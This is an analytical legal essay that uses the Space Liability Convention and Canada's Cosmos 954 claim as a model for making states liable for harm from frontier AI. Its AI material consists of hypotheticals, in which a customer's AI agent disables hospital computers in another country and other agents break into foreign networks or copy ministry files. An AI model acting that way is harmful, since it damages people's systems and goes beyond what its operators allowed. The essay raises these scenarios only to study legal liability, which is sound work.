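# The 1972 Space Liability Convention and the Cosmos 954 claim as a model for AI harm

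## What the 1972 Liability Convention is and why states accepted it

The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), or Liability Convention, is a United Nations treaty. Under it, a state that launches a space object must pay for the damage the object causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless. The same rule applies to a state whose territory the object is launched from. Canada is the only state that has made a formal claim under the treaty, after the Soviet reactor-powered satellite Cosmos 954 fell on northern Canada in 1978.

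The rule is unusual in international law because a government pays for an accident, possibly one caused by a private company, and the victim does not have to show that the government did anything wrong. Could a similar rule bind the states that host frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models? In a hypothetical hospital example, a company of State A trains a model in State B and serves it from State C. A customer in State D runs an agent on the model (a program that carries out long tasks by itself), and the agent disables hospital computers in State E. Under a rule like the one for satellites, State E would claim compensation from a government, the "host state", without having to prove negligence. It is not obvious which of the other four states should count as the host. No full proposal to copy the space rule for AI seems to exist, so any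 mapping from one to the other is original analysis, not a summary of law or of a draft treaty.

### Responsibility, liability and fault

International lawyers distinguish state responsibility from state liability. State responsibility is what a state owes when it breaks an international obligation. For example, a government that dams a shared river after promising its neighbour not to must end the breach and make good the loss. State liability is a duty to pay for damage whether or not the state broke any obligation. Launching a satellite is lawful, but if the satellite falls on a barn abroad, the launching state must still pay for the damage.

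Pedrazzi (2008), in the encyclopedia entry *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, calls a duty of this second sort rather unusual in international law and notes that scholars are far from unanimous about whether the space rule belongs in that category. Pedrazzi explains the rule as a form of fair redistribution. Spaceflight benefits humanity but is dangerous, so people on the ground should not be left to bear the cost of its accidents.

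Liability also varies in strictness, depending on what the victim must prove and which excuses the defendant may raise. Under fault liability, the victim must show carelessness or intent. An injured cyclist can recover damages from a driver only if the driver was at fault, for example by speeding or looking at a phone. Under strict liability, the victim needs to show only that the activity caused the harm, though the defendant can still raise some excuses. The owner of a chemical plant must pay for harm from a leak even if the staff were careful, but may be excused if an earthquake split the tank.

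Absolute liability removes almost all of those excuses as well. If lightning knocks a rocket off course and into a village across the border, the launching state still pays. The Soviet-bloc delegations wanted an exception for such events (*force majeure*), but the majority refused. Foster (1973), in *The Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*, a study of the negotiating record, cites the British and Indian delegates for the view that all that mattered was whether the damage would have happened without the launch. Not every writer separates strict from absolute liability, and Foster uses "strict or absolute liability" as a single phrase.

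### Articles VI and VII of the Outer Space Treaty

The Liability Convention elaborates the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the founding text of space law, and in particular two of its articles.

Article VI makes states responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private body carries them out, and requires private activities to have "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". This departs from the ordinary rule that a company's conduct is attributed to its government only if there is some special link, such as government direction. According to Pedrazzi, the prevailing reading of Article VI automatically attributes everything that private bodies do in space to their national state. Pedrazzi has also defended a milder reading, under which the state owes only authorisation and supervision. It could then escape responsibility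 by showing that it had done both properly and that the company had acted beyond its control.

Applied to AI, the prevailing reading would make a host state responsible for a developer's conduct as if it were the state's own, while the milder reading would require the state only to regulate competently.

Article VI was a compromise. At the start of the space age, the Soviet Union wanted to ban private activity in space. Its delegate, quoted by Foster, argued that the aim was to ensure "no irresponsible acts were perpetrated". The United States wanted private companies to be free to operate, and it already had one, the Communications Satellite Corporation, established under a 1962 act of Congress. Article VI allowed this but made a government responsible for each company, so the Soviet Union could hold the United States to account for misconduct by American companies.

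The bargain left the word "appropriate" vague. Pedrazzi thinks that both the state where the activity takes place and the state of the company's nationality can qualify, so several states may be responsible for one private activity. Multinational companies have made the difficulty worse. Canada's delegate raised it at the 2026 session of the UN's Legal Subcommittee on outer space, according to the United Nations' *Outer Space* transcript, an unofficial text produced by speech-recognition software. The delegate said that a company may run different segments of one space activity in different jurisdictions, and that the appropriate state may then be "simply not obvious". The delegate suggested looking at how states behave. On this view, a state that chooses to authorise a foreign company has in effect declared itself the appropriate one and must continue to supervise it. The company in the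 hospital example would raise the same problem, because its training, servers and registered seat are in three different countries.

Under Article VII, a state that launches an object, procures its launch, or supplies the territory or facility for it is "internationally liable" for damage the object does to another party to the treaty or to that party's people, whether on Earth, in the air or in space. The article does not list fault or a breach of law as a condition. It also has no link to Article VI, so the state that must pay for damage done by a company's satellite can be different from the state that must supervise the company.

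Foster found Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty badly imprecise because it left open which craft count as "objects", whether each partner in a joint launch owes the whole sum or only a share, what counts as damage, and who settles disputes about it. States tried to answer these questions in the Liability Convention, which they had begun drafting well before the Outer Space Treaty existed.

### The negotiation, 1963 to 1971

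In 1959 a temporary UN committee listed liability among the legal problems that deserved priority, and delegates raised it again when the Legal Subcommittee first met in 1962. States with no rockets had an interest in the issue because, as Sierra Leone's delegate pointed out, they were "potential victims of a space vehicle mishap". But the Soviet Union and its allies wanted general principles before detailed rules, while the United States, Canada, Sweden and others preferred to start with specific problems.

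In December 1963 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles for outer space, after debates in which responsibility and liability figured prominently. But a declaration does not bind states as a treaty does, and in 1966 the subcommittee broke off its work on liability to turn the principles into the Outer Space Treaty. In 1967 states also completed an agreement on the rescue of astronauts, ahead of the liability text. By the end of 1969 the General Assembly had expressed its "deepest dissatisfaction" at the delay.

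The French delegate defended liability without fault for damage on the ground by arguing that justice should favour the state that suffers the damage, because it has been passive and gained nothing, whereas the launching state has chosen to act and benefits from doing so. Foster saw a weakness in borrowing the rule from domestic law. In common-law countries, a business under absolute liability usually passes the cost on to the community that benefits from its activity, but nobody had a practical way to spread the cost of space accidents across the world. The subcommittee adopted the rule anyway, though four other matters delayed agreement on the text.

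The Convention does not cap compensation, although the United States wanted an upper limit on what a launching state could owe and Hungary's draft also contained one. Neither country's draft named a figure. The American delegate argued that other treaties imposing liability without fault had limits, that states could revise the figure from time to time, and that it would be high enough to cover all foreseeable damage. France and Austria doubted that anyone could set a realistic figure, Brazil and Bulgaria thought a limit was incompatible with full compensation, and Iran feared that launching states would take less care. India and Japan rejected the comparison with other treaties because the activities those treaties covered were subject to inspection and safety standards, while spaceflight was not. Several delegations would have accepted a very high limit if victims could pursue the excess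 under general international law, and the United States seems to have been willing to agree to that.

Hungary's draft excluded nuclear damage. Austria and the Soviet bloc, apart from Czechoslovakia, supported the exclusion. The Soviet delegate argued that nuclear damage belonged in a separate treaty and that the risk was minimal. This dispute was tied to the one over capping liability because, as Bulgaria noted, a treaty that excluded the worst accidents would have less need of a cap. Canada and the United States replied that a victim state could hardly separate radiation damage from the damage caused by impact or explosion. India offered to accept the exclusion if the space powers formally promised to put no nuclear material in orbit. All the delegations eventually agreed to cover nuclear damage, also without a cap. Within seven years of the Convention's adoption, the Soviet satellite Cosmos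 954 fell on Canada with a nuclear reactor on board.

Delegates disagreed about which state's law should determine the amount of compensation. Canada and Belgium proposed the law of the claimant state. A larger group, including France, Australia and Brazil, preferred the law of the place where the damage occurred. The Soviet Union, Hungary and Czechoslovakia wanted the law of the state that would have to pay. Each choice invited abuse, since a claimant state could pass a statute that increased its claim and a launching state could pass one that reduced what it owed. The delegates agreed to base the amount on international law and "the principles of justice and equity" rather than any national law. Compensation must restore the victim to the condition that would have existed without the damage. Foster traces this formula to an American draft.

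The Soviet bloc refused any procedure in which a tribunal could impose a final decision on a state that had not agreed to it. Under the compromise, a three-member Claims Commission can rule on a dispute, but its award is only a recommendation unless both sides have accepted it as binding. Foster thinks there would probably have been no convention without this concession.

The General Assembly approved the text on 29 November 1971 by 93 votes to none. Canada, which later brought the only claim under the convention, abstained along with Iran, Japan and Sweden. The four abstained mainly because they thought the articles on the measure of compensation and the settlement of disputes were too weak.

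### What the superpowers traded

The Soviet Union and its allies lost most of their opening positions on substance. They failed to keep private companies out of space, to exclude nuclear damage, to make *force majeure* a defense, or to have compensation set by the law of the state paying it. They won state supervision of private companies and prevailed on enforcement. The United States gave up its proposed cap on liability and agreed to be responsible for its companies. In return, it got private access to space, a broad definition of damage and its own formula for compensation.

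The Soviet Union may have accepted a very broad duty to pay partly because nobody could compel it to pay a particular sum. Foster cites no delegate who said this, so it remains an inference from the outcomes. If it is right, states may be less willing to accept a similar rule for AI that a court could enforce.

The Convention was also easier to accept because in 1971 the states that would have to pay were mostly launching their own rockets. A government that signed was promising to pay for accidents largely within its own control. According to Pedrazzi, private launches became important only in the two decades or so before 2008. A host state for AI, by contrast, would be promising to pay for harm caused by private companies from the start.

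### Entry into force and main provisions

The Convention opened for signature on 29 March 1972 and entered into force on 1 September 1972, when Niger became the fifth state to ratify it, after Bulgaria, Mali, Ireland and Ecuador. None of the five was a major space power. Verdragenbank's *Convention on International Liability for Damage caused by Space Objects*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 9 October 1973 as the ratification date for the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom. Canada joined in February 1975 and declared that it would treat a Claims Commission's decision as binding towards any state that accepted the same obligation. The database records no such declaration by the Soviet Union.

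On 1 January 2025 the Convention had 100 parties and the Outer Space Treaty had 116, according to the corrected count in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025). At least sixteen parties to the Treaty therefore have only its Article VII to rely on, as Foster had expected some states would. Membership of the Convention is still growing slowly. At the 2026 session, the Philippines reported that the Convention was before its Senate.

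The Liability Convention defines damage as loss of life, injury or other harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. A launching state is absolutely liable for damage on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight, and can reduce that liability only by proving gross negligence or intent on the claimant's side. For damage to another state's space object anywhere else, it is liable only if it or its people were at fault. States that launch together are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can make any one of them pay the whole sum, and that state can then recover shares from the others. The launching state's own nationals get nothing under the treaty. Governments present claims through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage. If a further year of negotiation fails, either side can call for a Claims Commission.

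## Canada's claim after Cosmos 954 fell

The Liability Convention had been in force for five years when the Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954 on 18 September 1977. The satellite tracked ships by radar and ran on a small nuclear reactor containing about 50 kilograms of enriched uranium. At the end of the satellite's working life, a booster was meant to lift the reactor into a higher orbit, well clear of the atmosphere. The system failed, and the satellite began to sink with the reactor still attached. According to TASS, the Soviet news agency, the satellite suddenly lost pressure on 6 January 1978 for unknown reasons.

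Canada later described what followed in a Statement of Claim. It is available in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), from the space law collection of JAXA, the Japanese space agency. The Statement is Canada's version of events, but the Soviet Union admitted several of its main facts.

### The fall and the unanswered questions

At 11:53 Greenwich time on 24 January 1978, Cosmos 954 entered the atmosphere north of the Queen Charlotte Islands, off Canada's west coast, and broke up. Debris fell on parts of the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. The Soviet Union had not warned Canada that the satellite was about to fall or that it might come down there.

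Some other governments had known of the danger. CIA's *COSMOS 954, Crash of a RORSAT* (1978), a memorandum on foreign reactions to the crash, quotes a complaint in the British newspaper *The Guardian* that American officials had waited almost three weeks before telling other governments. Another CIA summary reports that German spokesmen said both the United States and the Soviet Union had informed West Germany, though it is not clear when. Canada had probably heard something from Washington too. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982), a legal study of the case, reports that President Carter telephoned Prime Minister Trudeau fourteen minutes after American and Canadian trackers confirmed the re-entry and repeated an earlier offer of help, which Canada then accepted at once.

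Later that day a Canadian official questioned the Soviet ambassador about the satellite and its reactor and asked for precise answers urgently. The ambassador replied that Moscow had expected the satellite to re-enter that day and that pieces might land near the Aleutian Islands. He said the reactor's design should have ensured its complete destruction in the atmosphere, and that any contamination on the ground would be slight and local. He offered to send specialists to help with the clean-up and take away the remains, but the Canadians answered that they urgently needed information.

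Canada asked again on 27 January, 8 February, 28 February and 13 April. The Soviet embassy supplied some technical details on 21 March, eight weeks after the crash, and more on 31 May. According to the Statement of Claim, the May reply was more useful in deciding what to do, but by then the first phase of the search was over.

Canada treated the Soviet Union's silence as a failure to limit the harm, but it is less clear that the silence broke a specific rule. In the days after the crash, the Swedish foreign minister complained that there was no obligation to inform countries threatened by a falling satellite.

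If an AI agent disabled a country's hospitals, that country would likewise need to know quickly which model was running, where, and how to stop it. Foreign companies would hold most of that information. The duty to pay for damage did not get Canada timely answers in 1978, so a liability rule for AI would probably need a separate duty to warn and to share information.

Canada had a much easier time proving where the debris came from. The UN had a record of the launch, one fragment carried Cyrillic lettering, and a Soviet academician acknowledged the debris's origin before a UN subcommittee on 14 February. In its note of 31 May, the embassy made the same admission about debris in the Northwest Territories. A state harmed by an AI agent might have no such physical evidence and no public record of which developer's model was involved.

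### The search and what it found

The Canadian Armed Forces and the Atomic Energy Control Board ran the search, called Operation Morning Light, with American equipment and specialists. The first phase lasted from 24 January to 20 April 1978 and the second from 21 April to 15 October, with a break for the spring thaw. An archived Health Canada page, *COSMOS 954*, describes Canadian and American crews flying with radiation sensors while teams on foot located fragments and packed them into shielded canisters. They covered about 124,000 square kilometres, mainly along a strip from Great Slave Lake north-east towards Baker Lake.

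All but two of the fragments the teams recovered were radioactive, some of them enough to kill. One gave off about 500 roentgens an hour, a lethal dose for anyone in contact with it for a few hours. The government sent the debris to its nuclear research establishment at Pinawa, Manitoba, for testing.

Schwartz and Berlin cite a technical report that puts the recovered debris at 65 kilograms. That is more than the reactor's fuel weighed, but most of the debris cannot have been fuel, since they also note that the whereabouts of much of the core remained unknown. A commonly repeated estimate is that the searchers recovered only about 1% of the fuel. The rest may have burned up at high altitude or come down as particles too small or scattered to collect. The teams did remove the most dangerous pieces they could find.

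The debris path crossed land on which Dene and Inuit communities lived, hunted and fished. Some debris fell near Fort Resolution, a largely Dene and Métis community on Great Slave Lake. There is little evidence of what residents experienced or what officials told them. At Baker Lake, an Inuit community, people asked a visiting officer what radiation would do to the caribou, the fish and themselves. Schwartz and Berlin, who repeat this from a military magazine, thought the residents were clearly very worried and that the clean-up eased their concern. They also noted that Canadians had done little research on the crash's psychological effects in the North, so their claim about the clean-up is little more than a guess. In 2022 the Dene broadcaster Dëneze Nakehk'o hosted an eight-part podcast on what the crash had meant for the land and people under the debris path.

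The Statement of Claim does not mention the Dene or the Inuit, and Canada sought no money for their anxiety, the hunting they had given up or the food they no longer trusted. Residents could not claim under the Convention themselves, so they depended on the Canadian government to decide which losses to include. Patients at the hospitals in State E would depend on their government in the same way.

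### What Canada claimed, and when

Canada spent almost C$14 million on the two phases and claimed a little over C$6 million.

| | Total cost (C$) | Amount claimed (C$) | Share claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I, January to April 1978 | 12,048,239.11 | 4,414,348.86 | 37% |
| Phase II, April to October 1978 | 1,921,904.55 | 1,626,825.84 | 85% |
| Both phases | 13,970,143.66 | 6,041,174.70 | 43% |

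Canada claimed less than it spent because it asked only for its incremental costs, meaning money it would not have spent without the crash. The claim excluded soldiers' ordinary salaries, which the government would have paid anyway, but included the cost of transporting soldiers to the search area. According to *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* (1989), a note in the Canadian Yearbook of International Law, Canada chose this approach because it read the restoration formula in Article XII of the Convention strictly.

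If State E followed the same approach after the attack on its hospitals, it could claim for outside engineers but not for the normal wages of its own computer emergency team. A state that had prepared well by keeping a large permanent team might therefore recover a smaller share of its costs than one that had to hire help.

Canada also left other sums out of its claim. According to Schwartz and Berlin, American help cost an estimated three million dollars, two million of it incremental, but the United States had never made repayment a condition and Canada did not claim this cost from the Soviet Union. Canada did not ask for interest on its own costs either, although Schwartz and Berlin thought it would have been justified. It only reserved the right to interest on any award a Claims Commission might make.

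Canada presented its claim to the Soviet Union on 23 January 1979. That date appears on the diplomatic note presenting the claim, number FLA-268, which the journal *International Legal Materials* reprinted as part of *Canada: Claim Against the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979). Christol (1980), in *International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*, cites both the note and a government communiqué of the same day. Schwartz and Berlin give 23 March 1979 in their main text, but their footnote dates the Statement of Claim to 23 January.

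Canada met the Convention's one-year deadline by one day. If Canada had first presented its claim in March, the Soviet Union could have objected that the claim was late.

Canada sent a second note on 15 March 1979 with a schedule of the second phase's costs. The reprint's editors note that these costs were lower than the Statement had indicated. Schwartz and Berlin, writing after the settlement, still give the claim as C$6,041,174.70. UPI (1981), reporting the settlement, put the Canadian bill at $5.13 million. That figure matches none in the Statement, so the official one is safer to use.

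### The four legal grounds

Canada based its claim "jointly and separately" on four grounds, drawn from treaties and general principles of international law, so that if one failed, the others could still succeed. Schwartz and Berlin examined each ground in detail and thought one of them was enough to win.

Article II of the Liability Convention makes a launching state absolutely liable for damage on the ground. The Soviet Union was plainly the launching state, so Canada had only to show damage. This was difficult because the debris had hurt nobody and hit no buildings. Canada argued that dangerous radioactive material had made part of its territory unfit for use, that this was damage to property, and that the search had been a reasonable way to reduce it. No state had claimed under Article II before, so this reading was untested. The legal scholar Peter Haanappel thought the Convention did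 not cover the cost of preventing possible damage, while Schwartz and Berlin thought Canada was entitled to all its incremental costs.

Canada also relied on Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty, an older and vaguer liability rule. No state had tested this rule in a claim over a fallen satellite either. Schwartz and Berlin thought it added nothing, because Canada and the Soviet Union had both joined the later Liability Convention, which spelled out the same rule in detail. They saw little sense in one of the two countries returning to the earlier text for a wider right. They cited the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which an earlier treaty between the same parties continues to apply only so far as it is compatible with a later one.

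Canada argued that the satellite had violated its sovereignty by entering its territory at all, by contaminating it, and by interfering with Canada's right to decide what happens there. The first argument was the most novel, since it would have required payment for an intrusion that did no harm. Schwartz and Berlin called it extremely weak and found practically no support for awarding even a token sum for an accidental, harmless intrusion. In *Trail Smelter*, the best-known pollution case, a tribunal made Canada pay for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia, but the fumes had damaged crops in Washington State. In the *I'm Alone* case, Canada had won $25,000 from the United States for an affront to its sovereignty, but the Americans had sunk a Canadian ship on purpose.

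They also offered a practical reason for that result. If two states expose each other to similar risks, each gains about as much from being free of small claims as it loses by being unable to bring them, and both save the cost of litigation. For AI, this reasoning would apply only between states that host developers of similar size. A state with no frontier developer creates no comparable risk for the others, so it would gain nothing from such an arrangement.

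The argument about Canada's right to decide what happens on its territory was more substantial. Australia had made a similar argument in 1973 against French nuclear tests in the Pacific, when it could not easily prove that fallout would make Australians ill. Its lawyers said Australia alone could decide how much artificial radiation its people should be exposed to. The International Court of Justice never ruled on the point, because France promised to stop testing in the atmosphere. Schwartz and Berlin found the argument highly convincing as general international law, but they did not think Canada could use it under the Convention, whose definition of damage does not cover an injury to sovereignty.

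The same distinction would matter for AI. On this reasoning, if an agent entered a foreign government's network by mistake and changed nothing, that state could protest but could not claim money under a treaty with the Convention's definition of damage. It would have a claim if the agent damaged property there.

Canada's most ambitious argument was that absolute liability, meaning liability without fault, had become a general principle of international law for activities with "a high degree of risk", binding states whether or not they had signed a treaty on the subject. As evidence, Canada cited the wide membership of the Liability Convention and the appearance of the same principle in many other agreements. Schwartz and Berlin partly agreed. They thought there was a strong case for strict liability for falling satellites even outside the space treaties, so that the United States would have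 owed compensation if its space station Skylab had caused damage in a country that had joined none of them. They did not argue that the same held for every dangerous activity.

Canada's reasoning also has a weak point. Governments often sign a treaty because they believe its obligations would not exist otherwise. The long argument over the Liability Convention suggests that its drafters thought they were creating new duties, at least in part.

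Of the four grounds, this one bears most directly on AI. If international law already imposed liability without fault for all highly dangerous activities, a victim of AI harm could argue that training or running a frontier model was one of them, without waiting for a new treaty. If the principle covers only activities that states have written into treaties, the host state would not be liable without fault until it signed a treaty covering AI.

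The 1989 Yearbook note adds a fifth basis, the Rescue and Return Agreement of 1968, which covers the return of astronauts and space objects. The Statement of Claim refers generally to "the relevant international agreements" but does not name this one.

### The Soviet position and the 1980 talks

The public record contains much less about the Soviet legal position than about Canada's. Moscow first defended itself in the press, where the academician Leonid Sedov told TASS on 4 February 1978 that the satellite had probably collided with another object, natural or artificial, and insisted that the Soviet Union had strictly observed the Outer Space Treaty. The CIA memorandum treats the collision story as a way to save face, since it put the cause beyond Moscow's control. It would have been a weak legal defence, because the Convention has no *force majeure* exception.

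In its formal reply to Canada, dated 2 May 1979, the Soviet government instead called the crash an unintentional emergency landing and pointed to states' duties to rescue astronauts and, on request, to recover and return space objects. This seems to imply that space law does not treat accidental arrivals as violations of sovereignty. Schwartz and Berlin thought this argument helped the Soviet Union against the claim for mere trespass but not against the claim for actual damage. Even a ship with a right to shelter in a foreign port during a storm may have to pay for a pier it breaks. They also doubted the comparison, because the Soviet government was not trying to save the satellite and had hoped it would burn up.

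The May reply evidently did not address the substance of the claim. Christol, citing a communication with Canada's Department of External Affairs, reports that Canada was still waiting for a substantial response in September 1979. A Soviet representative at the UN said on 28 September that one would come, but it had not arrived by the end of October.

Schwartz and Berlin expected Soviet lawyers to argue, if the case went further, that the Convention is a complete code, so Canada could not accept its advantages, such as liability without fault, and then look for wider rights in custom or in the Outer Space Treaty. They thought this argument was correct, and it fits what Soviet jurists had written elsewhere. In *International Space Law* (1976), a group of them preferred written treaties to custom and denied that custom formed in other activities could govern space. But no known document shows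 Soviet negotiators making the argument, and it would not have defeated the main ground of Canada's claim anyway.

Canada gained the right to request a Claims Commission in late January 1980, and the two governments met in February, June and November. The timing suggests that the prospect of a commission helped persuade the Soviet Union to negotiate, though nothing on record proves it. Canada never requested one. UPI reported that the third round produced a tentative agreement, which both governments then had to approve.

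Canada's ambassador, Geoffrey Pearson, and a Soviet deputy foreign minister, N. S. Ryzhov, signed the final Protocol in Moscow on 2 April 1981, more than three years after the crash. In its three articles, the Soviet Union agrees to pay C$3 million, Canada accepts the sum "in full and final settlement", and the agreement takes effect on signature (Government of Canada, 1981). The payment was about 50% of the claim and 21% of what Canada had spent.

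The Protocol contains no admission of liability, no finding of damage and no reference to the Liability Convention. It covers "all matters connected with the disintegration" of the satellite. In its Statement of Claim, Canada had reserved the right to ask for more money if it later discovered further damage. By accepting a final settlement on those terms, it appears to have given up that right, even though much of the reactor core was still missing.

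### What the settlement proves

Schwartz and Berlin called the payment an important precedent, and their view is reasonable. The Soviet Union paid even though both governments assumed throughout the negotiations that the crash was an accident. It was also a powerful state that no tribunal could bind without its consent. Canada had claimed only for search and clean-up, so the money is hard to explain except as a contribution to those costs. Other states could cite the case if dangerous debris fell on land again, and a launching state would find it awkward to claim that such costs were never payable.

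The argument against treating the Protocol as a precedent is that it was a negotiated settlement. No commission or court decided what "damage" meant, whether the clean-up qualified, or whether any of Canada's four grounds was sound. A state may settle because it believes it owes the money or because it wants the dispute to end. Under international law, a practice becomes binding custom only if states follow it because they think the law requires it, and a payment made without admitting liability is poor evidence of that belief. Some commentators go further and argue that the Convention has never really been applied, since the only settlement of a claim made under it does not mention the Convention.

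The size of the payment doesn't help much to decide between these views. The Soviet Union may have paid half the claim because it accepted some of the costs and rejected others, or because the two sides split the difference. Critics have taken the figure as evidence that the Convention gives victims too little, but the 1989 Yearbook note calls this an oversimplification. The note attributes the settlement to several considerations, including earlier lump-sum settlements between states, whether it was worth prolonging the talks, and politics. Canada had also weakened its opening position by leaving out 57% of its costs, and it might have settled for more if it had started from a larger figure.

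The stronger reading of the precedent goes too far, especially on the fourth ground. The settlement is decent evidence that a treaty imposing liability without fault can help a victim state get some money from a reluctant and much more powerful one, without a trial or proof of carelessness. It is weak evidence on what counts as damage, and no evidence that absolute liability applies to dangerous activities in general, because the Soviet Union never conceded that point and could have paid the same sum while rejecting it. A state seeking compensation for AI harm could cite Cosmos 954 as an example of how such a treaty might work, but not to show that the host state already owes it anything.

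## What a state owes today when an AI company on its territory causes harm abroad

No treaty makes a host state pay for damage that AI causes, so a victim state would have to rely on the general law of state responsibility. Under that law, a state is responsible for its own conduct but usually not for what private people and companies do on its territory. State E could therefore claim for its hospitals by showing either that the company's conduct counted as a state's own, or that a state broke its own duty by failing to prevent the harm.

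### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments often rely on them as a statement of existing law. Four of the situations they list could matter for AI.

A state is responsible for the acts of its organs, such as ministries, armed forces and police, even when officials exceed their orders. If a state's military cyber unit ran the agent that disabled the hospitals, that state would be responsible for the attack.

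A state is also responsible for what a company does when using public powers the law has given it. A private firm that guards prisoners is a standard example. If an AI company decided visa applications for a government, this rule would cover those decisions but not the rest of its business.

A state is also responsible for what a company does on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a strict test for control in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but the Court held that it would be responsible for their abuses only if it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. On that test, a government that funded an AI developer, bought its models or inspected its safety work would not be responsible for a break-in by one of the developer's AI agents.

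Finally, a state can make private conduct its own by acknowledging and adopting it afterwards. When students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it. The Court held in 1980 that this made the occupation an act of the Iranian state. A government might likewise adopt a developer's conduct if it discovered that the developer's AI agent was copying a foreign ministry's files and kept the operation going for its own use, though praising the company would not normally be enough.

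The hospital example fits none of these situations, because a private company sells a model to a private customer for commercial use. Under the prevailing reading that Pedrazzi describes, Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty would avoid this problem, but it applies only to space.

### What the victim has to prove under due diligence

State E's other option is to invoke due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable measures to prevent activities on its territory from seriously harming other states. The leading case is *Corfu Channel* (1949). In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships.

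The duty is to take reasonable measures, so a government that took them owes nothing, even if the hospitals went down anyway. The victim state has to show four things, all of which are hard to show with AI: that the duty covers the activity, that the other government knew or should have known of the danger, that it failed to do something it reasonably could have done, and that this failure led to the harm.

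Governments disagree about whether due diligence is legally binding in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts listed a version of it as a voluntary norm. The Netherlands has since described it as a legal obligation, while Israel has doubted that state practice supports one. State E might spend the first part of the dispute arguing about whether the duty exists.

A government's knowledge is hard to prove because the company, and perhaps the government itself, holds the evidence. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court said that control of territory does not by itself prove knowledge or shift the burden of proof, but it allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence. That evidence was sufficient because Albania was watching its coast closely and its lookouts could have seen ships laying mines. A government has no comparable view of a company's servers unless it requires the company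 to report what happens on them.

It is also unclear what a reasonable government should do, because there is no agreed international standard for testing agents, restricting their access to the internet or monitoring them during training. A host state with weak rules could argue that most other states have weak rules too. Governments can be expected to do more as the risks become better known, but that is little help to early victims.

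A claimant state must link even a clear omission to the damage. If State A never required its company to test agents for unauthorised break-ins, State E would have to show that such a test would probably have caught this behaviour, and that the company would then have fixed it. States B and C could each argue that another government was better placed to act.

### Does existing law already require states to regulate AI?

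A general legal duty to regulate AI would remove some of these difficulties. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have one. The article is about the risk that AI could cause human extinction, but much of its reasoning would also cover lesser threats to life.

Druzin and colleagues start from the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, states agreed that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against it. The principle began in environmental law and has since appeared in treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. Druzin and colleagues conclude that it is now a general principle of international law. They see experts' disagreement about whether AI threatens humanity as exactly the kind of uncertainty that calls for precaution.

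A state's duty of due diligence can include precaution. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that a state sponsoring deep-sea mining must act on "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the science is incomplete. If the same standard applied to AI, a government could not defend its inaction by saying that nobody had proved the danger.

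Druzin and colleagues turn last to human rights law, partly because human rights bodies can already hear complaints, whereas it may be hard to find a court with jurisdiction over a claim based on precaution alone. Under human rights law, states must avoid killing people and must also protect life from threats posed by private companies and natural disasters. In a case about deadly mudslides in Russia, the European Court of Human Rights said this duty includes regulating the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. Druzin and colleagues would apply the same duty to AI, though they leave the specific regulations to later work.

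How well this works depends on which duty a claimant relies on. The right to life is well established, but the article's own footnotes show that a general duty of precaution is disputed. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. Some scholars confine it to the environment. In 2025 the International Court of Justice treated precaution as part of due diligence, but in an advisory opinion on climate change. The article also describes a weaker reading, under which precaution allows a state to regulate an uncertain risk but does not require it to.

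The legal scholar John McGinnis also objects that regulating AI for existential risk would give up large and fairly certain benefits to avoid a speculative harm. Druzin and colleagues reply that choosing cost-effective measures is different from weighing all the costs of regulation against all its benefits. They add that Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of precaution, accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Their reply is fair for extinction but less convincing for an agent that breaks into a website, because a government could reasonably compare the costs and benefits in that case.

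The article's test for when the duty arises is more generous to victims than the one in older cases. In cases about police protection, the European Court has asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to particular people. Druzin and colleagues prefer the approach of the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights. In 2019 the Committee referred to "reasonably foreseeable threats", which need not be imminent or result in a death. They also cite a case that Torres Strait Islanders brought against Australia, in which the Committee considered dangers from rising seas ten to fifteen years away. The Committee found other violations but did not find that Australia had violated the right to life, so a distant threat can count but may not be enough to win.

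The European cases on dangerous activities also have limits, because they concerned hazards such as a waste site and a reservoir close to people's homes, where the authorities could identify both the hazard and the people at risk. Predicting whom a general-purpose model might harm is much harder. The trigger therefore seems easier to meet for a risk that has already materialised, such as agents breaking into outside systems, than for extinction.

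The remedy is the weakest part for a victim state. Druzin and colleagues say a state must hold those at fault accountable, give redress to victims and, after an attack, investigate and prosecute the people responsible for the AI system. They do not propose that one government pay another. A victim state could still invoke the general rule that a state must repair the injury its breach causes, but it would again have to show that better regulation would have prevented the damage.

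Druzin and colleagues suggest addressing the problem of proof by making developers show that their products are safe before releasing them. Judge Weeramantry argued similarly in a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests, reasoning that whoever creates a danger often holds the information about it. Druzin and colleagues admit that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a river.

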